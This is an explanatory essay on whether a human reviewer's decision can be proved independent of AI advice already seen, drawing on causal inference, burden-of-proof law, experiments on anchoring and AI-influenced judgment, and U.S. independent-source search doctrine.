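# Can a human judgment be proved independent of AI advice the reviewer has already seen?

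## What a claim of independence says

In human review, a person checks an AI system's recommendation and can change or reject it before anyone acts on it. Doctors review AI readings of scans, and judges in some American counties see a computed risk score before they set bail. Afterwards, the organization often asks the reviewer to confirm that the final decision was their own. That confirmation is a claim of independence, and it is hard to check because the reviewer has usually read the AI's advice before making it.

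*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes two forensic analysts who search thousands of digital files for a suspect. Laura's system suggests a match, highlights the evidence for it and reports high confidence. She reviews the output, finds it convincing and agrees. Sergio's system makes no recommendation and only gives him tools for exploring ambiguities and other readings of the data. After some deliberation, he names the same person, and both are right. A defense lawyer could not tell from their answers which of them had judged independently.

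The analysts are invented, but Benk and Miller ran an experiment on the same contrast. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time, and some had only exploration tools. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but every group that saw a recommendation wanted less evidence before answering "yes" than the people working unaided. The group with only tools did not differ significantly from the unaided group in how much evidence it wanted. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge did not predict how much evidence they wanted. These were lay people solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a forensic laboratory.

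### Three claims that sound alike

"The decision was independent" can mean at least three things:

- No exposure: the reviewer had not seen, heard or read the AI's advice when giving the judgment.
- No influence: the reviewer had seen the advice, but the judgment and the reasoning behind it are what they would have been anyway.
- Same decision: the advice may have affected the reviewer, who would nevertheless have reached the same decision without it.

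The claims are listed from strongest to weakest, and each implies the next. Advice that never reached a reviewer cannot have influenced them, and if the advice did not influence them, they would have made the same decision without it. A weaker claim does not imply a stronger one. Laura might well have named the same suspect unaided, after a longer search and on better grounds. The same-decision claim would then be true of her even though the advice did influence her.

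Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. "No exposure" is a claim about events, so the evidence for it is a log of when the advice was first open on the reviewer's screen, a timestamp on the judgment, and some assurance that no colleague mentioned the AI's answer. The log's value depends heavily on who keeps it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". The proposal is about software, but the objection seems to apply equally to a log that the reviewer's own employer can edit.

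"No influence" is a much more demanding claim because it covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Testing it would require comparing what the reviewer looked at, and how much evidence satisfied them, with what would have happened without the advice. The shift that Benk and Miller measured came from error rates over 20 trials per person, and a single judgment has no error rate.

The same-decision claim concerns only the result, not the reasoning behind it. A draft dated before the exposure would support it, as would a file so one-sided that hardly any competent reviewer could have decided otherwise, or a matching verdict from an unexposed reviewer (a second person who judges the case without seeing the advice). Of the three claims, it is the easiest to support after exposure. But it may fall short of what the affected person wanted, if they wanted someone to think about their case.

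### The decision nobody observes

In statistical notation, Y(1) is the decision a reviewer makes on a case with the advice, and Y(0) is the decision the same reviewer would make on the same case without it. The same-decision claim is then Y(1) = Y(0). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use this notation, with D in place of Y, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrestee, they define the judge's decision with an algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision without one, but the judge makes only one of the two.

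Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He allowed that people often get around it with assumptions. For example, someone can learn what a light switch does by flicking it on and then off, if the room responds the same way each time and the earlier flick has no lasting effect. A reviewer who has read the advice fails the second condition, because taking the advice away does not return the reviewer to the state they were in before reading it.

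Y(0) also needs a definition before anyone can argue about its value. "Without the advice" could mean that Laura works with no AI at all, with Sergio's tools, or with a different recommendation, and her answer might differ among these cases. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, make the general point that a counterfactual question is precise only once somebody has specified the alternative. They also ask whether a counterfactual has a definite truth value. A tired reviewer with a borderline file might decide differently on different afternoons, so Y(0) is perhaps better thought of as a probability than as a fixed answer in such a case.

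### Why agreement proves nothing

Suppose the AI recommends "match" in four cases, and suppose that, impossibly, both decisions were visible for each reviewer.

| Case | AI's advice | Y(0), without advice | Y(1), with advice | What the file records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | match | match | match | agreement |
| B | match | no match | match | agreement |
| C | match | no match | no match | disagreement |
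| D | match | match | no match | disagreement |

In case A, the reviewer reads the evidence exactly as they would have read it alone. In case B, the reviewer would have cleared the suspect, but the advice changed their decision. Both files record the advice as "match" and the decision as "match". These records can't distinguish the two cases because they don't include what the reviewer would have decided without the advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) classifies decision-makers in much the same way, by what each would do under every possible recommendation, including none.

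Disagreement with the advice is also weaker evidence of independence than people tend to assume. In case C the reviewer kept their own view, but in case D the reviewer would have said "match" and gave the opposite answer after seeing the advice, perhaps because they distrusted the machine. The advice influenced the reviewer in case D, even though the file makes the judgment look independent.

Researchers who study reliance on AI ran into this difficulty and responded by leaving some cases out. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. They scored reliance only where the first answer and the advice differed. Where the two already matched, they argue, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it on their own judgment. Guo,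 Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the exclusion into their definition. The reliance level is

γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ],

where a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's recommendation and y^H is the person's own answer before seeing it. If the two recommendations are the same, γ has no value.

This practice is not yet universal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, ten of which use an older scoring rule based only on whether the final decision followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Under that rule, a person who gave a wrong answer, saw the AI give the same one and kept it counts as over-relying on the AI. Another ten use the newer rule, which excludes this and every other case of initial agreement as "N/A". Twenty of the 22 experiments collected a first answer before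 showing the advice. An ordinary case file often has no such answer, and without it no one can tell which agreements existed before the reviewer saw the advice.

Better results do not prove independence either, because a team can score higher when its members defer more to an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice with and without explanations, the explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the experiment detected no difference between the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice and their effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

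### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

If nothing in the file distinguishes case A from case B, the outcome of a dispute depends on who has to prove what. The party with the burden of proof must prove the claim, and loses if the proof falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the proof must be. Most American civil cases use preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries, defines as "more probably true than not true". The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* describes a stricter standard, clear and convincing evidence, which requires a firm belief that the claim is highly probable.

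The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is tied. In *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Labor Department rule under which a worker claiming benefits won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court rejected the rule because the worker carried the burden, so a tie meant that the worker lost. Suppose a file shows only that the reviewer saw the advice and agreed with it, and that this leaves the evidence evenly balanced on whether the advice changed the decision. The agency loses if it must prove that the reviewer would have decided the same way without the advice, while the person challenging the decision loses if they must prove that the advice changed it.

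American law has an established way to divide this burden. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a teacher without tenure said that a school board had declined to rehire him because he had criticized a dress code to a radio station. The U.S. Supreme Court required the teacher to show first that his protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The board then had to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Applying this rule to AI advice is an analogy, but the rule fits the same-decision claim closely and puts the burden of proving Y(0) on the party that made the decision and holds the records.

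### One decision and a thousand

What counts as proof also depends on how many decisions the claim covers. An agency that wants to show that AI advice rarely changes its reviewers' decisions can withhold the advice at random and compare the average decisions with and without it. But Holland cautions that when effects vary a lot from case to case, the average effect "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it" to a particular case.

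Dawid, Musio and Murtas illustrate the gap with a numerical example. A large trial finds that 30 percent of headache sufferers recover with aspirin and 12 percent without. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Of 100 people like her, 30 recover with the drug. If the 12 who would have recovered anyway are all among those 30, the other 18, or 60 percent, owe their recovery to the aspirin. If none of the 12 are among them (the drug would have to keep all 12 from recovering), all 30 owe their recovery to it. So the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 0.6 and 1, and a bigger trial would not narrow the range.

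The same arithmetic applies to the bail hearings. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when the judge had. Leaving sampling error aside, if a judge saw the recommendation and agreed with it, the probability that the judge would have decided differently without seeing it is between about 7 and 40 percent. The low figure assumes that seeing the recommendation never leads a judge to decide against it when they would otherwise have agreed. The high figure assumes that this happens in about a quarter of all cases, which is hard to believe.

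On these figures, the same-decision claim is 60 to 93 percent likely to be true in that one case. That is enough for a preponderance of the evidence if a court will accept a bare statistic about one person, which is disputed. But the figure is the same for every agreement in the trial, including those the recommendation caused. An agency that made this argument in a thousand such cases would win them all, and the claim would be false in roughly 70 to 400 of them. The figures give good support for the claim that most of the thousand decisions would have been the same, but an individual defendant can't use them to find out whether theirs is one of those.

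Records of the steps between advice and judgment can rule out influence, but they do little to prove it. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, consider a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. For a healthy child who took it, the probability that the medicine was the reason lies between 0.5 and 1. Confirming every link in a long chain of similar steps from medicine to health raises the lower bound only to 0.58, whereas a missing link can bring the probability down to zero. For AI review, this suggests that a log showing that the reviewer opened the advice and spent time on it will not prove influence. A trustworthy log showing that the advice never reached the reviewer does rule influence out, so "no exposure" is the claim most likely to be provable.

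### Who needs the proof

Courts need to know Y(0), the judgment a reviewer would have made without the advice, when someone contests a decision that a person made with an AI's help. They may soon need it for their own work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check default judgments, the rulings a court enters when a defendant never responds. The study counted over-reliance when assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers had got right. It used the unassisted reviewers' answers in place of Y(0), which could not be observed for the assisted reviewers.

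Regulators need claims of independence because many of their rules assume that a human really decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every regime relies on. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, insists that human input be "meaningful", but *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes papers, suppliers and deployed systems for rarely making clear how to achieve this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, as one remedy, auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI to check for rubber-stamping. An auditor who sees only the decisions will face cases A and B again, and so needs some record of what the reviewer thought before the advice arrived.

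Developers face a less visible version of the problem because they train and test models on human judgments. If the people supplying those judgments had already seen a model's answer, the test partly compares the model with itself. An estimate of the AI's influence across the whole dataset is usually enough for a developer, but not for a defendant contesting one bail decision.

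## How advice changes a judgment, and why the reviewer may not notice

In case B, the AI's advice turned a "no match" into a "match". Advice can do this by shifting the reviewer's answer towards the AI's, by steering the search for evidence, by changing which facts seem to matter, or by making the reviewer more willing to give any answer at all. Researchers have measured the first of these effects most precisely.

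### The pull of an answer already seen

Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen first on the judgment made afterwards. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, when they showed that even an irrelevant number draws later estimates towards it. Where the judgment is a number, researchers often measure the pull with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

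weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, sees the AI's estimate of 80 percent, and settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 would give a weight of 0, and adopting 80 would give 1. A final answer of 30 would give −0.25, because the pathologist moved away from the advice. If the first estimate had also been 80, the denominator would be zero and the weight, like Guo and colleagues' reliance level, would be undefined.

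The formula can't be used without the first estimate. If a file records only the advice (80) and the final answer (60), the pathologist may have started at 60 and ignored the AI, started at 40 and moved halfway to the advice, or started at 20 and moved two thirds of the way.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) collected first estimates for this task by having 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimates on the screen, which gave 560 pairs of answers. The mean weight was about 0.51. They used a variant of the formula that divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The variant equals the ordinary weight whenever the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice, but differs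 when people move away from the advice. The final answer of 30 in the example would score about 0.17 instead of −0.25.

Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and equally good, so a weight near one half is not in itself a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about 30 percent of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk in which the mean weight was about 0.54.

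Some of the 0.51 may also have nothing to do with the AI. Nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without it, and an expert who sees the same image two weeks apart may well give two different estimates. The variant counts any such difference as reliance. As a check, Rosbach and colleagues ran a regression, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. But an expert's careful second estimate and a good AI's estimate should both be close to the truth, so they would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI. Better evidence of real influence is that the experts still moved toward the AI's estimates, though less, when those estimates were poor. The effect also grew under time pressure, with a mean weight of 0.48 when the experts could take their time and 0.54 when they had ten seconds per image.

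Most of these changes did not affect the practical conclusion. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells, and the experts' estimates crossed that threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 cases. In 29 of those cases the AI's advice corrected an error, and in the other 38, about 7 percent of all cases, the expert replaced a right answer with a wrong one. So anchoring can affect a large share of an expert's estimates while the same-decision claim remains true for most of the decisions based on them.

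A judgment between two options can't move partway toward advice, so researchers count how often people switch their answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 32.72 percent of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3 percent of those where it was the same.

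### Where the reviewer looks, and what seems to matter

A reviewer who has just read "match" can try to refute the suggestion or look for evidence that fits it. Psychologists call the tendency to look for evidence that fits confirmation bias. Laura's system had already highlighted the evidence in favor of its suspect, so she could check every highlighted item honestly and still never open the file that would have made her doubt. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which forensic examiners also showed this bias when they learned irrelevant facts about a case.

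Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes the reviewer's search for evidence shorter as well as more selective. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The system's influence is especially hard to reconstruct in the second case, because the log would contain no advice about the problem even though the lack of a warning reassured the reviewer.

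The evidence for selective search of AI output is less direct than the evidence for anchoring, because most of these experiments recorded people's answers, not what they looked at. Benk and Miller found that people wanted less evidence before saying "yes" once they had seen a recommendation. This is consistent with selective search, but people could also lower their standard without changing where they look.

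Advice can also change the decision of someone who doesn't follow it, by drawing their attention to part of the problem. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined decisions about fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Some physicians saw a single treatment recommended by the AI, others saw a few options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

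Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8 percent of decisions, compared with 8.0 percent without advice. Others seem to have followed it only in part. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a plan one step away from it in 38.8 percent of decisions, compared with 25.5 percent without advice, though this difference was not statistically significant. They often kept the recommended fluids and changed the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with a recommendation led physicians to reassess the patient and then move partway towards it. In a log that records only "followed" or "not followed", these decisions would count as "not followed", and a reader might mistake them for independent ones.

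This influence seems to have done little harm and perhaps some good. A panel of five specialists had rated every plan beforehand. Physicians given a single recommendation chose a top-rated plan in 56.3 percent of decisions, compared with 47.1 percent for unaided physicians, but the difference was not significant. Always following the AI would have produced a top-rated plan in only 31.8 percent. A hospital might be happy with the physicians' results, but it still couldn't say that the advice had no influence.

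### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Instead of deciding, reviewers can often ask for another scan, pass the file to a colleague or record that the evidence is insufficient. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how access to an AI's answer affects people's willingness to decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and let participants decline any question. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so sensible reliance on a good source could not explain a drop in "I don't know" answers.

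The table shows the average share of questions that people declined when no money depended on the answer. The participant numbers for experiments 2 to 4 also include groups who could win or lose money.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: stored AI answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% |
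| 3: on request, without confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions and got fewer of them right. Without money at stake, 9.2 percent of their responses were correct, compared with 27.5 percent for people who had no AI. Some of them must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed. Yet they felt much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

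Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. In experiment 4, people who saw the AI's answers declined 7 percent of questions under these terms, while people without the AI declined 39 percent. Of the five experiments, this one is closest to ordinary AI review, where the recommendation is usually on the screen whether the reviewer wants it or not. But film trivia is very different from a bail hearing, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people become just as reluctant to decline when the AI is usually right. A professional who must sign the decision might also be more willing to decline than a volunteer with 10 cents at stake.

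This route adds a case, E, to the earlier table, which allowed only "match" and "no match". In case E, the reviewer would have called the evidence inconclusive without the advice, but says "match" with it. The file records agreement, but the same-decision claim is false. The reviewer had not yet formed an opinion when they saw the advice, so if asked later, they can truthfully say that the AI didn't change their mind.

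### Whether people notice

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran two experiments on writing assistants, comparing how much the assistants influenced people with how aware people were of that influence. They published the experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays on public issues, and the researchers had set the assistant to favor one side.

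In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others wrote while an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words, all in favor of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had written unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent of them who had accepted none of the suggested words. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not seem to explain the whole shift.

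The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before they wrote. Those who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote without it did not move. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment on 1,506 people, in which a biased assistant shifted opinions about social media.

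Few participants in the 2026 experiments noticed the AI assistant's influence. About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither step reduced the shift in their views. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. An organization that handles AI influence by reminding its reviewers to think for themselves is relying on much the same remedy as those warnings.

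These figures don't prove that any particular participant was wrong to deny the influence. A mean shift of half a point could come from everyone moving slightly, or from a minority moving a long way while the rest didn't move and correctly denied being influenced. The shift was also in opinions, which may be easier to change than a reading of a case file.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, came closer to checking individual reports. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon. Each person rated a product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to make them clearly positive or clearly negative. They measured how far each source moved a person by the change in that person's rating right after reading it. People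 then ranked the sources by helpfulness.

Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6 percent of observations, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28 percent. "I listen to people over AI," one participant wrote. Summaries had much more influence when people read them before the reviews than after, while reviews had about the same influence in either position.

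People may know that a source affected them and still think it was useless, so a ranking of helpfulness isn't quite a report of influence. Wang and colleagues also did not plan this comparison. Still, the sources people ranked higher did tend to influence them more, though the correlations were modest, between 0.22 and 0.25 in absolute value.

The physicians in the sepsis experiment were more forthcoming about the AI's influence. After each case, they could tick any of eight ways in which the AI might have affected their thinking. Physicians who had seen a single recommended treatment were more likely than the others to say that it gave them an initial plan or made them second-guess the plan they had. Some described similar effects in their own words, including one who wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

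So people can notice some kinds of influence. A physician who makes a plan and then doubts it can remember and report that doubt, but a reviewer who reads the advice before forming a view has no earlier view to compare with the later one. The form of the question may also have helped, because people can more easily be candid about a list of specific effects, some of which reflect well on them, than about "Did the AI influence you?"

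Even so, the physicians' reports should not be read as a measurement, because Sivaraman and colleagues compared them between types of advice but did not check them against how far each physician had actually moved. At the group level, the match is imperfect. Physicians who saw a single recommendation reported the most influence on their plans, but they chose the plan the AI had named only 18.8 percentage points more often, compared with 22.9 points for physicians who saw several options. The second group, however, had two or three named plans to choose from instead of one.

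A reviewer's confidence is no better as evidence of independence, because the advice may have caused it. In the pathology experiment, the experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI's estimates, and greater confidence in an aided answer tended to go with greater reliance on the AI.

### Whether training helps people set information aside

Courts have long tested this ability, because judges often learn things that the rules forbid them to use. They hear about inadmissible evidence when they decide whether to exclude it, and sometimes they must then decide the case as if they had never heard of it. Jurors face the same demand, which Judge Learned Hand described in 1932 as a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

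Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, ran experiments in which judges decided cases after learning such facts. The judges had difficulty disregarding five kinds of information:

- what a party had demanded during settlement talks
- a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege
- the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped
- a plaintiff's past criminal convictions
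- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

This information affected decisions even when the researchers had reminded the judges that it was inadmissible, or when the judges had excluded it themselves.

The same judges successfully ignored information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They also decided whether the police had probable cause for a search without being influenced by what the search found. Probable cause is the level of suspicion the police need before they search, so what they find afterwards should not count. Practice alone seems a poor explanation for why these two tasks went better, since judges regularly hear settlement demands too.

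Wistrich and colleagues conclude that judges generally cannot avoid being influenced by relevant but inadmissible information. By analogy, reviewers may struggle to disregard AI advice. Advice from a system that is usually right is highly relevant to the answer, and ignoring it would probably make a reviewer less accurate. The two successes rule out the strongest pessimistic view, that nobody can ever disregard what they know, but they don't show which kind of task AI review most resembles.

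Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies in a 2006 meta-analysis and found that inadmissible evidence still affected verdicts after a judge had told jurors to ignore it. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. It would be easy to try the same with reviewers by explaining why they should disregard the AI's advice.

More experienced reviewers rely less on AI advice, but they still rely on it. In Rosbach and colleagues' regression on pathology experts, the weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, then 10–15, then over 15). That makes a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, which is substantial against an average weight of about 0.51. However, only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the estimate is based on little data at the bottom of the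 range.

Professionals tend to rate their own resistance more highly than this evidence supports. Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries. Most agreed that bias is a problem in forensic science, but few thought it affected them. Most believed either that they were immune or that they could reduce bias by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing, in which the examiner doesn't receive information that could bias them. The survey didn't test the respondents' casework, so some of them may have been right about themselves. But if nearly everyone in a profession claims to be unaffected by bias, the claim is little help in identifying those who are.

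### What "it did not affect me" is worth

A reviewer can sincerely deny that the advice influenced them and still be wrong. The participants in these studies had little reason to lie, but many of them were probably mistaken. A sincere denial is stronger evidence of independence the more often it comes from people the advice didn't influence, compared with people it did. If both groups deny influence equally often, the denial doesn't help tell them apart.

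Wang and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit on how strongly a denial of AI influence counts as evidence, if a low ranking of the AI summary can stand in for a denial. The summary had the larger influence in about 27.5 percent of observations, and people ranked it above the reviews in 15.6 percent. Even if every one of those high rankings was correct, people would have missed the summary's larger influence in 43 percent of the cases where it existed. If people also always gave the summary a low ranking when it had not been the larger influence, a low ranking would be 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times as likely without the larger influence as with it. Someone who began at even odds would then be about 70 percent confident that the summary had not been the larger influence. The true figure is probably lower, because people sometimes credited the summary when the reviews had influenced them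 more. Nobody has measured the ratio for professional reviewers, who might do better than shoppers or might, like the forensic examiners, be more confident that they are immune.

Seventy percent would satisfy a preponderance of the evidence, and if the rest of the file leaves the question evenly balanced, even a weaker denial could decide it. Organizations therefore have a strong reason to collect denials, but collecting them routinely would destroy their value as evidence. If every reviewer must tick a box that says "the final decision was my own", the same tick will appear in the files for case A and case B, so it can't help tell the two cases apart.

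An admission of influence is stronger evidence than a denial. A physician who says that the AI made them reconsider is reporting something they noticed, usually with nothing to gain. A physician who denies influence is reporting only that they noticed none, and a reviewer in case B or case E might honestly say the same. A bare denial is almost no evidence for the no-influence claim. It supports the same-decision claim slightly better if the reviewer can add a detail that somebody else can check, such as the conclusion they wrote down before the advice appeared, but then most of the evidence comes from the note. Courts have had to assess similar denials from witnesses who heard testimony they were not supposed to hear.

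## How courts test independent source and inevitable discovery

Police officers sometimes search a building illegally, return with a warrant, find the same evidence and say they would have come back even without the first search. A reviewer who agrees with the AI and claims to have decided independently is in a similar position, because both saw the answer early and say it made no difference. American courts have been working out since 1920 what proof to require from the police. They developed these tests for searches and interrogations, so applying them to AI review is an analogy.

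### The exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since 1914, federal courts have enforced it with the exclusionary rule, under which judges refuse to admit evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search. *Fourth Amendment* (Graveline, 1988) describes how the Supreme Court extended the rule to state trials in 1961 and barred officers from testifying about what they had learned during an unlawful entry.

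The rule also covers evidence that the police find indirectly, which lawyers call the "fruit of the poisonous tree". If officers illegally read a letter that mentions a storage unit and then search the unit, a court can exclude what they find there as well. Otherwise, the police could use illegal evidence as a lead and bring only the results to court.

The main purpose of the exclusionary rule is to deter officers from breaking the law by ensuring that they gain nothing from it. But exclusion also keeps true evidence from juries and can free guilty people. The Supreme Court therefore tries to leave the police no better or worse off than if they had obeyed the law. That baseline is the legal counterpart of Y(0), the decision a reviewer would have made without the advice.

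Courts recognize two exceptions to the rule that excludes evidence from an illegal search. Under the independent source exception, a court admits evidence that the police also obtained lawfully from a source unconnected to the illegal search. Under the inevitable discovery exception, it admits evidence that the police would have found lawfully anyway.

### Independent source before Murray

The idea of an independent source comes from *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at home and, while holding them, took every book and paper from their company's office. A judge ordered the government to return the originals. By then prosecutors had studied and copied them, and they used what they had learned to subpoena the same papers. The company refused, and the trial court fined it $250 for contempt.

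The Supreme Court reversed. The subpoenas were lawful in form, but the prosecutors knew what to ask for only because of the illegal seizure. Justice Holmes added that the government could still prove the facts in the papers, like any other facts, if it learned them from an independent source.

In *Segura v. United States* (1984), the Court found an independent source. Drug agents had been watching Andres Segura and Luz Marina Colon for weeks when a buyer told them that Segura had sold him cocaine. They arrested Segura in the lobby of his building, entered the apartment without a warrant and saw scales and packaging. Two agents stayed inside until a warrant arrived, about 19 hours after the entry. In the search that followed, agents found almost three pounds of cocaine, more than $50,000 in cash and records of drug sales.

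The lower courts excluded what the agents saw when they first entered. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, admitted what they found only later, because every fact supporting the warrant came from sources unconnected with the entry and was known to the agents before they entered. A reviewer could make the same kind of argument with a dated note that contained all the evidence for a decision and was finished before the advice appeared.

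The dissenters in *Segura* objected that Colon or her friends might have removed the drugs if agents had not occupied the apartment. The majority called this speculation and compared the occupation with a stakeout from outside, which would also have kept the drugs in place. So the answer depended partly on what the judges imagined happening instead of the illegal entry, just as Y(0) depends on what "without the advice" means.

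### What the agents in Murray had to prove

In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Court considered what should happen to things that agents see during an illegal entry and then find again with a warrant, a question *Segura* had left open. Federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston and leave about 20 minutes later. Officers stopped both vehicles and found marijuana. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse, saw burlap-wrapped bales and left without touching them. They kept watch outside while colleagues applied for a warrant, which a magistrate issued at 10:40 p.m., about eight hours after the entry. The agents went back in and seized 270 bales, along with notebooks listing customers.

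The Court assumed that the first entry was illegal. It held that the bales could still be admissible if the search under the warrant was "genuinely independent" of the entry. The search would fail that test if either of these things had happened:

- What the agents saw inside had prompted them to seek the warrant.
- They had told the magistrate what they saw, and this had affected the decision to issue it.

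The magistrate's decision was easier to check. The agents had left the entry out of their application, so the magistrate never learned about the bales and could not have been influenced by them. In AI review terms, this was a claim of no exposure, and the application supported it.

The agents had no such defense for their own decision to seek a warrant, because they had already seen the bales. The appeals court said it was "absolutely certain" that the entry had contributed nothing to the warrant. The Supreme Court found, by four votes to three, that this certainty lacked support, because the trial judge had never explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant without the entry. The judge had found that they went in partly to prevent the destruction of evidence, which suggests that they may already have planned to return with a warrant. The Court did not consider this clear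 enough and sent the case back for the trial court to decide.

Justice Marshall, in dissent, doubted that any court could make that finding reliably. Before entering the warehouse, the agents had not begun a warrant application or, according to the FBI supervisor, even discussed one. The agent who later wrote the application had been inside. The only direct evidence of the agents' intent would be their own testimony, and a defendant could do little except argue that the judge should not believe it. Marshall wanted proof from historical facts that others could check, such as an application already under way.

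Justice Scalia replied for the majority that a trial judge need not accept the officers' word, and that the exception would not apply where the facts made it implausible. He also thought that officers who already had enough evidence for a warrant would be foolish to enter first, since they would later have to persuade a court that the entry had changed nothing. Graveline largely sided with the majority, arguing that courts could look at the circumstances of the entry and the officers' good faith without always requiring verifiable historical facts.

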